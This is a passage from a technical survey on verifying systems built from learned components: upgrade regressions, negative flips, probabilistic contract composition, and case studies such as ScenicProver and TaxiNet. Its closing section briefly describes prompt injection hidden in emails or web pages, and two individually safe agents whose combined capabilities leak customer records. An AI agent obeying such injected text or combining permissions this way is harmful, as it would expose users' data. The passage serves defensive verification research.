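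The result depends partly on the choice of measure. The old network was trained on distance errors, so it may still be better by that measure, and a developer who compared distance errors might have kept it. However, a single measure may not suit every later component. Here, the car detector needs accuracy far away and the pedestrian detector needs it nearby.

### Evidence from driving simulations

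*Fixes That Fail* proves that self-defeating improvements can happen, but not that they are common. Some methods assume they don't happen. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), which presents a method for choosing a language model for each step of a larger program, assumes for its analysis that improving one step never makes the system worse.

The assumption that a better component makes a better system is often a fair approximation. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that common measures of detection quality correlate strongly with how well a simulated car drives. These measures predicted driving performance better than measures designed around the planner, the component that chooses the car's path. But all of the paper's experiments used the same planner.

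Whether better object detection improves driving can depend on the planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) improved the output of three object detectors and passed it to two planners. One planner completed more of the test drives with all three improved detectors, but the other did so with only two of them.

A correlation across many detectors also doesn't bound the damage from a particular error. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) searched for harmful errors and found perception outputs with nearly perfect quality scores that still led the planner to break driving rules. Together, these results suggest that a better detector usually improves average driving performance, but they don't justify replacing a detector without checking the contract.

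### Upgrades of language models

Many programs now pass a request through several language models, or through one model several times with different instructions. Their developers regularly have to replace these models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that providers retire commercial models roughly every 12 months, and that instructions written for one model may not suit the next. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined such changes in open-source applications and found that only 16% of the replacements also changed a test file.

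Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test ruled out chance as a likely explanation. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, but 6% of the problems became reliably worse. On instruction-following tests, the average rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the items became reliably worse.

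From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under a strict check, but by only 0.04 under a looser one that ignores some formatting differences. Almost all of the loss therefore came from failing to follow the required format exactly. A person reading the answers might not care, but a program that expects that exact format might reject them.

These figures concern single models. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) studied the retriever, the component of a larger system that finds passages for a language model to use in its answer. They replaced BM25, an older method based on matching words, with three neural retrievers. On one set of 3,452 questions, BM25 found at least one relevant passage among its top ten for 1,600 questions. The best replacement did so for 2,959, but failed on 63 of the questions where BM25 had succeeded.

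The final answers were also checked for another set of questions. One of the new retrievers lost the relevant passages for 143 questions, and 24 answers changed from right to wrong. Those 24 are about 0.4% of the questions for which BM25 had found relevant passages. In nearly all the other cases, the language model had already been wrong with the old passages. Most of the retriever's losses therefore did not make the system worse, although this test used only one rather small language model.

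A better retriever can also do harm through the irrelevant passages it returns. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages. According to *The Distracting Effect* (2025), this improves retrieval, but the irrelevant passages that still reach the top are more likely to mislead the language model. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) likewise found that more advanced retrieval returns more distracting passages. Answers may still improve on average because it returns more relevant passages too. But a language model that can handle obviously irrelevant text may fail when the irrelevant text is plausible.

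### Corrections that made a pipeline worse

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied a customer-service agent with four modules, each a call to a language model. The first rewrites the customer's request, the second plans, the third (the router) chooses a tool, and the fourth writes the reply. To find the weakest module, they replaced each module's output in turn with that of a stronger model. The router caused the most failures.

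They then added five examples of corrected mistakes to the router's instructions. Their failure score combines another model's ratings of how badly each module went wrong, and averages 1.87 when the agent's first action is correct and 4.69 when it isn't. The corrections raised the score by 0.24 for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and by 0.68 for one based on Qwen3-32b, but barely changed it for Llama 4 Scout. Adding corrections to the first module instead lowered the score for all three agents, though none of these improvements was statistically significant on its own.

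Yoon and Kim suggest that each module adapts to the typical mistakes of the one before it, and they call this implicit arrangement a "Linguistic Contract", though it guarantees nothing. The two agents that got worse were those whose routers most often compensated for earlier mistakes, but three agents are too few to establish a cause. The language models' weights did not change during the experiment, so "adapts" can only mean that some modules happen to cope well with certain mistakes.

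Replacing the router's output with a reference answer improved both tested agents, by 2.01 and 1.80. Giving the router a stronger model made almost no difference. As with the captions and the disparities, perfect output from the faulty component helped, but a partial correction could do harm.

*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports a clearer case in pipelines that solve mathematics problems in stages. Each later stage receives only the previous stage's text, which may leave out part of the original problem. As a repair, the study gave the full problem to the stage either before or after the interface where information is lost. Giving it to the later stage worked better for all seven models tested. On one of the two problem sets, giving it to the earlier stage produced worse results than no repair for all seven models.

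### Counting the cases that got worse

The simplest remedy is to count individual failures as well as comparing averages. A negative flip is a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as

P(new model wrong | old model right).

This helps only if "right" is defined by what the rest of the system needs. Suppose the braking car's developers call an estimate right if its error is at most 20%. Both estimators are then right at every distance, so the new one has no negative flips. The failure shows up only if "right" means that the car brakes in time. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that separate tests of an agent's component can guide its development, but that deciding whether to deploy the component requires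 running the agent on the full task.

Developers can also train the new model to avoid negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an approach that starts by requiring the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit. To make training practical, the approach replaces this hard constraint with a distillation term, which penalizes the new model for outputs that differ from the old model's. Training can then accept some negative flips in exchange for fewer other errors. For the braking car, the penalty would pull the new estimator back towards 0.8 of the true distance, which would help keep the car safe but give up part of the gain in accuracy.

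*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a different training method, which protects the classes an image classifier already knows but may make it learn new classes less well. Backward-compatible training of latent vectors involves a similar compromise.

Another option is to keep both models and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that predict a negative flip, such as the new model's confidence or how much the two models' probabilities differ. No signal worked best for every task and every pair of models. When they sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model, only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The old model corrected some of the new model's errors, but it also missed questions that the new model would have answered correctly.

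Retrieval is easier because the system can use both retrievers' results. If the language model receives the top ten passages from each retriever, it loses none of the passages the old one found, but it may have to read twice as many. Irankhah and Arif also merged the two rankings and kept only ten passages. For one retriever, this reduced lost questions from 97 to 23, but it also reduced the net gain from 1,177 questions to 873.

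### Networks that are monotone by construction

A network's output never falls when an input rises if all its weights are zero or positive and it uses nonlinear functions, such as ReLU, that never fall as their input rises. Such a network is monotone in the mathematical sense, but a better component can still make the system worse, as in the braking example, where every component is monotone.

Monotone components still make replacements easier to check. Since a shorter estimate never delays the braking, any estimator that never reports a longer distance than the old one is a safe replacement, however inaccurate it is. The new estimator fails this test at every distance. Monotonicity also simplifies the proof for a single network. When each input is bounded, the output is smallest with all inputs at their lower bounds and largest with all inputs at their upper bounds. Evaluating the network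 at these two points gives the exact output range without a solver.

These benefits require inputs for which an increase always pushes the output in the same direction. A controller should brake no later when an obstacle is closer, but no similar rule relates the brightness of one pixel to a pedestrian detector's output.

### Retraining the components together

If the estimator and controller train together, training can adjust the threshold to suit the new estimates. For neural networks, this means passing the final error back through all the components and adjusting their weights together.

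Wu and colleagues say this may not be feasible because a component may belong to another company, use incompatible software or need retraining much more often than the others. One model may also serve thousands of later models whose needs conflict. For programs built from language models, *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) adds that the usual training method doesn't apply because it needs a derivative for every step, and some steps in these programs have none. *ADOPT* (2025) instead adjusts the instructions for all the steps together while leaving the models fixed, which improved final results over existing methods on five data sets.

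Joint retraining is a good remedy when only average performance matters, but it makes modular proofs much less useful. Engineers must recheck the premises of every changed component, as they would after retraining a shared backbone. The components may also learn to compensate more closely for each other's errors, which would make it harder to replace one later.

### Testing a replacement against the old contract

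A test of the old contract would reject the new estimator immediately, because it reports 46.2 metres at a true distance of 44, where the contract requires a value below 40. The engineer can raise the controller's threshold and prove the new pair safe, or put an adapter after the estimator. An adapter that multiplies every estimate by 0.8 produces estimates of 0.84 times the true distance, so braking starts at 47.6 metres. This satisfies the old contract, and the car brakes later than it did with the old estimator.

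The test works only if the contract states what the controller relies on. An engineer who derives the contract from the controller gets the limit of 0.89, but one who writes it from the old estimator's test results may get "the error is at most 20%" and approve the replacement. Dependencies that nobody has noticed, such as a language model's tolerance for certain mistakes, have no written contract to test. Wu and colleagues suggest restricting what can change at the interface, for example by calibrating a classifier's confidence to match how often it is right. This removes some hidden dependencies but can't remove them all.

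Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a broader set of checks on a simulated robot arm whose skills were replaced in six rounds. Before activating a new version of a skill, their program checks that

- other components can still call it,
- the existing safety rules still constrain it,
- its behaviour hasn't changed in a harmful way,
- the robot can still stop safely or return to the old version.

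When every new version was installed without checks, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the checks, it completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations. Running new versions alongside the old ones, without letting them control the robot, revealed 40% of the regressions, none of which the earlier isolated tests had caught.

If a proof isn't possible, developers have to judge a replacement from a sample of test cases. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, warn against approving a model because a test has found no significant harm. Harm is harder to detect in a small or noisy sample, so weaker evidence makes a model easier to approve. Their method keeps the old model unless there is positive evidence that, in each important group of cases, the new model's average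 score is at most a set tolerance below the old one's.

A simulation compared the two rules on 32 groups of cases, with 512 test cases per group. The new model was slightly worse than acceptable in one group. The "no detected harm" rule approved it in 99.7% of trials, and the stricter rule approved it in 2.6%. Even the stricter rule checks only averages.

The stricter rule also needs a lot of data. In experiments with real digit images, it rejected every new model, including some with better average accuracy, because the test sets were too small to rule out harm. With the bound that Zhang and colleagues use, halving the margin by which a model beats the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of test cases needed to approve it.

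## Combining guarantees that hold only with some probability

A sample of test cases can show that a detector is correct about 99% of the time, but not that it is always correct. For most perception networks, these measured rates are the best evidence available. Reasoning about the whole system therefore requires contracts that allow occasional failures, and rules for combining the probabilities of those failures.

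Let a run be one complete use of the system, such as one drive, drawn at random from a stated mix of roads, weather and traffic. A contract (A, G) holds with probability at least p if

P(A ⇒ G) ≥ p.

A run satisfies A ⇒ G if the guarantee holds in it or the assumption fails. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for a tool that combines proofs with tests. The probability p that a run satisfies A ⇒ G means little unless the mix of conditions and the length of a run are also given. For example, at ten images a second, a network that is wrong on one image in 10,000 makes an average of 3.6 mistakes an hour.

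### Rare assumptions

A high value of P(A ⇒ G) can come from a good component or from an assumption that rarely holds. The two causes are visible in the formula

P(A ⇒ G) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(G | A)),

where P(G | A) is the probability of the guarantee in runs where the assumption holds. Suppose a pedestrian detector has a contract for fog, and 1% of drives are foggy. A detector that fails in every foggy drive satisfies this contract with probability 99%, although P(G | A) is zero.

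Rearranging the formula gives a lower bound on the more informative number:

P(G | A) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)/P(A).

If half of all drives satisfy the assumption, p = 99% means the guarantee holds in at least 98% of those drives. For the fog contract, p would have to be 99.99% to ensure 99% success in fog. An engineer should therefore report P(A) along with p. ScenicProver's reports include the number of tests that violated the assumption, which helps expose this problem.

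### Adding up failures

The implication is still the right thing to combine, because ordinary logic applies within each run. In a run where two components both satisfy their contracts, the composition theorem applies and the composed contract holds too. The composed contract can therefore fail only in runs where at least one component violates its own contract. If these violations have probabilities of at most q1 and q2, the composed contract fails with probability at most q1 + q2. For n components, this gives the union bound:

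P(all n contracts hold) ≥ 1 − (q1 + … + qn).

Ten stages that each succeed in 99% of runs therefore all succeed in at least 90% of them. If the failures are independent, the figure is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. If all ten stages fail in exactly the same runs, it is 99%. The Fréchet bounds give the full range, with pᵢ for the success probability of stage i:

max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(p1, …, pn).

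The lower limit is the union bound again. Nobody can narrow this range without knowing how the failures are related, because each limit is the exact probability for some relationship between them. The lower limit is of little use for long chains. If each of 100 stages meets its guarantee with 99% probability, the lower limit is zero, while the probability that all of them do would be 36.6% if failures were independent.

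### When failures coincide

Independence matters much more when one component backs up another. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians, and it is in danger only if both miss the same one. The Fréchet bounds for two failures are

max(0, q1 + q2 − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(q1, q2),

so the probability of a joint miss lies between 0 and 1%. If the misses are independent, it is 0.01%. Assuming independence improved the figure for the ten stages by less than half a percentage point, but here it can make the system look 100 times safer than it is.

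The upper end is realistic if the detectors are two heads on a shared backbone, where a single image can mislead both.

Separate networks can also fail together. Suppose 2% of pedestrians appear in fog, each detector misses half of those, and neither misses anyone else. Each detector then misses 1% overall. Even if the misses are independent within the fog, both detectors miss a quarter of the pedestrians there, or 0.5% of all pedestrians, which is 50 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the two overall rates.

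The direct remedy is to run both detectors on the same images and count the pedestrians that both miss. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 pedestrians with no joint misses.

### Testing a stage on the outputs of the one before

For two stages in sequence, the chain rule gives the exact probability that both guarantees hold:

P(G1 and G2) = P(G1) × P(G2 | G1).

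Each additional stage contributes another factor, which is its success rate in runs where all the earlier stages succeeded. The most common mistake is to use success rates measured on clean inputs for these factors.

One network might find a runway's corners in an image, and a second might compute the aircraft's position from them. The corner network is accurate to within 3 pixels in 99% of images. The position network succeeds in 99% of tests, but those tests use corners that people marked by hand. Multiplying the rates suggests that the pair succeeds 98% of the time. If corners that are off by a pixel or two reduce the position network's success rate to 80%, the true figure is 79.2%.

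A success rate is an average over inputs, so it can change when the mix of inputs changes. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every input in a given range. If a verifier has shown that the position network works for all corners within 3 pixels of the true ones, that result holds however often the corner network produces each error within that range.

Conditional testing fixes this problem. The engineer runs the corner network on 10,000 images, keeps the roughly 9,900 cases where its output satisfies G1, and feeds those outputs to the position network. The share that satisfies G2 is an estimate of P(G2 | G1). The images must come from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and the correct corners and position must be known for each one. The engineer must also retest the position network whenever the corner network changes, even if the position network hasn't. Testing a change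 to the position network takes less work, because the engineer can reuse the corner network's stored outputs.

Learning how the position network behaves when the corners are wrong is harder, because the same 10,000 images contain only about 100 such cases.

Dividing a system into stages can also increase the total testing required. Showing that a whole system succeeds in at least 99% of runs, with 99.9% confidence, takes 688 tests without a failure. Reaching 99% through the union bound with ten stages requires each stage to succeed in 99.9% of runs, and showing this takes about 6,900 tests per stage without a failure. Testing in parts is therefore worthwhile mainly when stage tests require much less effort than whole-system tests, when only one stage has changed, or when proofs can replace some of the tests.

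### Confidence intervals for the taxiing aircraft

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied statistical contracts to TaxiNet, a perception network for taxiing aircraft. They replaced the camera and network with a table of measured error rates and used PRISM to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn too far.

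Some of these rates are estimated from few examples. For instance, only 398 of the 11,108 test images show the aircraft at the far left. The researchers therefore used a second tool, FACT, to turn the counts into confidence intervals for the safety of the whole system, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. FACT could not get beyond four steps in two hours with intervals in the table, whereas PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second with single numbers.

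The interval analysis also left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never mistook a heading to the left for one to the right in 2,101 images. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the true rate of that error is below about 0.14%, so the calculated intervals may be too optimistic.

The study also contains an example of conditional testing. A runtime check looks for patterns in the network's activations that tend to accompany large errors, and 82.1% of the images pass it. Păsăreanu and colleagues recomputed the table from only those images, since the controller receives only estimates that pass. Overall accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for the heading and from 62.4% to 65.8% for the position, and the calculated risk of an unsafe state fell. However, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.8% when the aircraft was moderately to the right of the centre line.

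If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. In the model, every image has a 17.9% chance of failing, regardless of whether the previous one failed, so the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 1 in 30 million. But images that a slow aircraft takes moments apart look almost the same, so one failure makes the next much more likely. The real system would probably abort far more often than the model predicts.

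### Combining proofs and tests in ScenicProver

ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence for a component's contract:

- Tests in a simulator, which draws random scenes from a program written in the language Scenic. The tool converts the number of successes into a lower bound p with a chosen confidence c. If someone repeated the whole series of tests many times, the bound would be correct in at least a share c of them.
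- A proof in Lean 4, a program that checks every step. A proved contract has p = 1.
- An assumption, such as a sensor manufacturer's specification, with whatever p and c the engineer is willing to state.

To compose two contracts with bounds p1 and p2, the tool uses the union bound, which gives p1 + p2 − 1. It multiplies the confidences, so two contracts at 99.9% confidence give 99.8%. Vin and colleagues assume here that the pieces of evidence are independent, but the assumption makes little difference to the result. Without it, adding the two 0.1% chances of a wrong bound gives 0.2%, which also leaves 99.8% confidence.

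A new operation called weak merge combines contracts that cover different conditions. If one contract has bound p1 when A1 holds and another has bound p2 when it doesn't, the merged contract has the bound

p1 × P(A1) + p2 × (1 − P(A1)).

If a proof covers the runs where A1 holds, then p1 = 1 and all the tests can go to the remaining runs.

In the main case study, a car must brake automatically behind another car. It measures distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's error is at most 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's error has the same limit in clear weather. The camera's error has no guaranteed limit. When both conditions hold, at least two of the readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth, so the median is too. This proof covers 35% of the scenes, and the researchers spent eight hours simulating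 the other 65%. For comparison, they spent another eight hours testing the perception system in all conditions.

| | Tests in all conditions | Proof for 35% of scenes, tests for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Successful simulations | 3,374 of 3,594 | 3,446 of 3,643 |
| Further scenes covered by the proof | 0 | 1,876 |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

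The values in the last row are one point lower than those in the row above because both analyses assume that the brakes work as specified with at least 99% probability. The table therefore compares two ways of testing perception. Neither column comes from counting how often the complete car kept its distance.

The counts also give a reason to doubt the size of the gain. If the radar and laser meet their specifications in the simulator, both analyses estimate the same success rate for perception. But the observed rates are 93.9% and 96.4%, and with this many tests, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The simulated sensors may sometimes exceed the error limits that the proof assumes. The difference between the two rates accounts for about 2.5 of the 3 points gained, and covering more scenes accounts for only about half a point.

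Clearer evidence comes from a second case study, in which a simulated drone had to fly along a wall in wind without coming too close to the wall or the ground. A proof covered the 53% of scenes in which the sensors and the drone's controls stay within their rated conditions. After eight hours, the combined method gave a lower bound of 99.81% on the probability of success, compared with 99.61% for testing the drone as a whole. This roughly halves the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%. No test failed in either analysis, so the gain came entirely from the extra scenes that the proof covered.

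Writing the Lean proofs for the car by hand took a lot of time. For the drone, the coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. The researchers didn't have to trust the agent, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks the proofs.

Neither case study contains a trained perception network. The car's camera, for example, is a formula that adds random noise to the true distance. The bounds also apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

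### Probabilities inside the contract

Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, put the probabilities inside the assumption and the guarantee instead of attaching one to the whole contract. Their basic statement has the form

P(μ ≤ 0) ≥ p,

where μ is a quantity that should not be positive. An example is "the temperature is comfortable with probability at least 80%". A given system either satisfies such a statement or doesn't, so the usual definitions of refinement and composition still apply. By contrast, *Probabilistic contracts* describes an earlier theory for contracts about a system's reliability and availability.

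Each statement in the 2017 theory concerns a single moment. If a battery's charge is above its minimum with 99% probability at each of ten moments, the union bound guarantees only a 90% probability that it is above the minimum at all ten.

Checking a contract is fast for linear systems with normally distributed noise. The quantity μ then has a normal distribution with some mean m and standard deviation s, and the statement is equivalent to

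m + z s ≤ 0,

where z depends on p and is about 2.33 for 99%. In other words, the average has to stay 2.33 standard deviations on the safe side of the limit. Li and colleagues replace s with simpler upper and lower bounds that suit standard optimisation software. Checking refinement for a system with 100 state variables took about 20 milliseconds, a twentieth of the time for the exact formula. The simpler bounds sometimes leave the answer open and need refining. The researchers also used the method to design a controller for an aircraft's power supply, where the demand from each device varies randomly.

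*Quantitative Verification and Design Space Exploration under Uncertainty with Parametric Stochastic Contracts* (Oh, Lora and Nuzzo, 2022) leaves some numbers in probabilistic contracts open. A program then searches for values at which the components' contracts together satisfy the system's requirements. The paper tests this on a perception system with several sensors, where it could help engineers decide how much error to allow each sensor.

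All these calculations need a known distribution for the noise. An engineer can often measure this distribution for a battery or a motor, but nothing ensures that a network's errors follow a normal distribution, or the same distribution on every street.

### When conditions differ from the tests

The union bound, the Fréchet bounds and the chain rule are theorems about probability, so they hold in any conditions, but the rates that engineers put into them may become wrong when conditions change. Fog can make the corner network less accurate, which also gives the position network worse inputs, so both factors in the chain rule fall. For the two pedestrian detectors in the earlier example, the probability of a joint miss is 0.5% overall but 25% on a foggy day.

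TaxiNet's error rates changed drastically with the light. Watson and colleagues counted its estimates separately in bright and dark conditions. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, the network was correct on 964 bright images and reported a particular wrong heading on 44. In the dark, it was correct on 499 images and reported the same wrong heading on 621. A confidence interval computed from bright images doesn't account for this change, because it covers only sampling error. More bright images would narrow the interval around an error rate that is wrong for dark conditions.

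If only the mix of conditions changes, an engineer can recalculate the bound from the rate for each condition. Suppose a detector succeeds 99.9% of the time by day and 90% at night. Its overall rate is 99.4% if 5% of driving is at night, but about 95% if half is. The bound from a weak merge changes in the same way. If the braking car drove only in rain and snow, the proof about its sensors would cover none of its journeys, and the whole bound would depend on tests in those conditions.

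Let d be the largest amount by which a change of any kind alters the probability of any event. A contract that held with probability p before the change then holds with probability at least p − d. If d is 5 percentage points, a bound of 99% becomes 94%. However, nobody can calculate d for camera images.

A contract that includes probabilities can still be violated. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, a margin of 2.33 standard deviations shrinks to 1.16, and the probability drops from 99% to 88%, which breaks a guarantee of "at least 99%".

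Watson and colleagues apply the chain rule to a journey through any sequence of modeled scenarios. Let x be the probability distribution of the aircraft's state at the start of a scenario. They look for an error limit ε such that if x keeps the probability of an error in every possible scenario at or below ε, then so does the distribution at the end of any scenario completed without an error. A solver checks whether a given ε meets this condition, and if the check fails, they try a larger ε. By the chain rule, n scenarios then all succeed with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The result does not cover scenarios left out of the model.

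In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu treats the taxiing analysis as an average case that a system should at least pass. She suggests using detectors for unfamiliar inputs as runtime checks. She also suggests leaving the error rates as unknowns and analyzing the whole system to find which values are acceptable.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, developed a way to test whether an old guarantee still applies in a new environment. It has three steps:

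1. From data in the original environment, they compute an interval for each probability that a true state leads to a given estimate. With confidence 1 − α, the intervals contain the true values.
2. A model checker assumes the worst values within the intervals and proves that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β.
3. From data in the new environment, they compute how plausible different values of the same probabilities are. The chance that the new values lie inside the old intervals is 1 − γ.

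The result is a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Wider intervals in the first step make it easier for a new environment to fit, but they also weaken the safety bound because the model checking must include worse cases.

Peper and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal whose position it could only estimate. The original proof guaranteed a success rate of at least 58.4%. In four further data sets from the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with biased estimates, it succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of attempts, and 1 − γ was 0.0000 each time, so the method detected that the old guarantee was false in all ten. But they left out environments with smaller changes, which they couldn't clearly label as familiar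 or unfamiliar, and an engineer would need the test most in those cases.

They compute 1 − γ for each state separately and report the median. Taking the lowest value would be safer, but a few states with little data can push it close to zero even when nothing has changed. However, the nested guarantee requires the old intervals to be valid in every state, and the median can stay high even if perception has changed completely in a third of the states, possibly the ones closest to an obstacle.

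## Contracts for systems of learned agents

A language-model agent works in a loop, unlike a perception network, which turns one image into one estimate. The model reads the text so far and chooses an action, such as searching the web or sending an email. A program then carries out the action and adds the result to the text. The agent may also exchange messages with other agents. The proof rules still apply to the agent while its weights stay fixed, but contracts about it are much harder to write and keep true.

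Contracts between learned agents are hard to write partly because a message can be any text, whereas a speed in km/h has one meaning and a detector's labels come from a short list. Measuring the distance between messages doesn't help much, because "pay the invoice" and "don't pay the invoice" are nearly the same text but call for opposite actions.

The agent's next action also depends on its whole context, which may include a stranger's email or web page. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection. A contract for the model would have to assume that no such text arrives, but nobody can list all the texts that might mislead the model. Finally, many agents use a model that another company runs and can update, and some tasks may fail more often after an update even if average performance improves.

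### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proved a theorem that seems to rule out modular guarantees for agents. Spera models a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules, each of which adds new capabilities once all the capabilities it requires are present. The closure cl(A) of a set of capabilities A contains A and everything the rules can produce from it. An agent with capabilities A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capability.

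The smallest example has three capabilities and one rule:

u1 and u2 → f, where f is forbidden.

Agent 1 has only u1, so its closure is {u1} and it is safe. Agent 2 has only u2 and is safe for the same reason. Together they have {u1, u2}, and their closure is {u1, u2, f}. For example, u1 could be reading customer records, u2 sending email outside the company, and f leaking the records.

The rule has to require both capabilities at once. If every rule required just one, anything the two agents could reach together, one of them could also reach alone. Spera acknowledges that the effect is familiar, since security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine individually harmless privileges. Spera's stronger claim is that checking components separately can never guarantee the safety of the whole, however carefully they are designed.

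Whether this applies to assume-guarantee reasoning depends on what a separate check includes. The calculation cl({u1}) = {u1} treats agent 1 as if nothing else existed. Let P be the property that f never becomes available. Written as triples, the claims about agent 1 are:

- ⟨true, agent 1, P⟩ is false, because it covers every environment, including those that supply u2.
- ⟨the environment never supplies u2, agent 1, P⟩ is true.

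The basic rule can use the second triple only if ⟨true, agent 2, agent 2 never supplies u2⟩ also holds. It doesn't hold, so the rule doesn't apply and no false conclusion follows. The theorem therefore refutes isolated checks, which make no assumption about the other agent, but not assume-guarantee rules.

Spera distinguishes the result from assume-guarantee reasoning partly because neither agent violates its guarantee. But that also happens in an ordinary assume-guarantee proof when an assumption fails. For example, a speed sensor operating outside its temperature range doesn't violate its contract, but the car's guarantee no longer holds. Knowing which assumption is false also suggests a repair, either taking u2 away from agent 2 or filtering its outgoing email for customer records.

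Spera's own remedy is to pool the agents' capabilities and compute the closure of the combined set. This takes time proportional to the size of the rule list, so checking the whole system is fast. Replacing an agent with one that has only some of its capabilities requires no new check, because removing capabilities never adds anything to the closure. The hard part is listing the capabilities, since an agent that can write and run its own code has no obvious complete set.

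To find out how common joint requirements are, Spera examined 900 multi-tool runs from two public data sets. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed two or more capabilities together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. A program inferred the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people who labelled a tenth of those runs by hand largely agreed with each other. Spera also planned to analyse two more data sets but had no results from them yet.

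The 42.6% figure suggests that a check that follows dependencies one at a time would misdescribe many real tasks. It does not measure danger, because joint requirements can be harmless. In Spera's travel example, issuing an itinerary requires both a flight booking and a hotel booking.

Another theorem in the paper is that a new capability adds less to the closure the more capabilities an agent already has. The paper's own smallest example disproves this, because u2 adds one capability to an empty set but two, u2 and f, to {u1}. Spera's guarantee for a method of choosing new capabilities depends on this theorem, but the result about the two agents does not.

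### Three layers of checks around a language model

If each agent needs a contract, someone has to make sure that the agent keeps it. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, leave the language model unchanged and surround it with checks. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns this request into a plan, which passes through three layers:

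- The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects plans that leave out the water, enter a room during rest hours, or go through a bathroom with the cameras on.
- The operational layer checks whether the current surroundings are among those for which the robot is certified. It cancels the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor.
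- The functional layer checks the robot's movements as they happen. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm when it hands over the water.

Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. By the chain rule, the probability that all three guarantees hold is a product of three factors, one for each layer.

Information also flows back. If rearranged furniture blocks the way in room 18, the functional layer reports this to the user layer, which has the plan recomputed.

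The argument against a single layer is that checks need information that becomes available at different times. Two runs could have the same plan, with room 15 open in one and closed in the other. A check made before any observation must give the same answer for both. Two other runs could have the same plan and the same initial surroundings, but a resident steps in front of the robot in only one. A check that finishes before the robot moves can't distinguish them. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a design with fewer than three stages either misses some failures or hides all three stages inside one program, where nobody can audit them separately.

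This is a convincing argument against relying on a single check, such as a filter on the model's text. The case for exactly three stages is weaker. A robot could observe its surroundings first, then check the plan and the surroundings together before moving. Bensalem and colleagues exclude this design by requiring that the first check use no observations. They do so because physical actions are often irreversible, but irreversibility only requires the check to come before the first action.

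The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet estimate the three factors reliably for a language-model agent. The usual confidence formulas require independent samples, but each step in a run depends on the text before it. The paper also notes that a model may produce different plans for the same instruction. This alone is not an obstacle, because a fixed model that chooses its words at random can still produce independent runs. Counting complete runs instead of steps would avoid part of the dependence problem, but it takes far more data and fails if the agent remembers earlier runs.

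Combining the layers also adds the uncertainty in each estimate to the uncertainty of the total. If the same language model does the work in several layers, one misleading prompt can make them fail together. When the provider updates the model, the wording of the contracts stays the same, but someone has to measure all the probabilities again.

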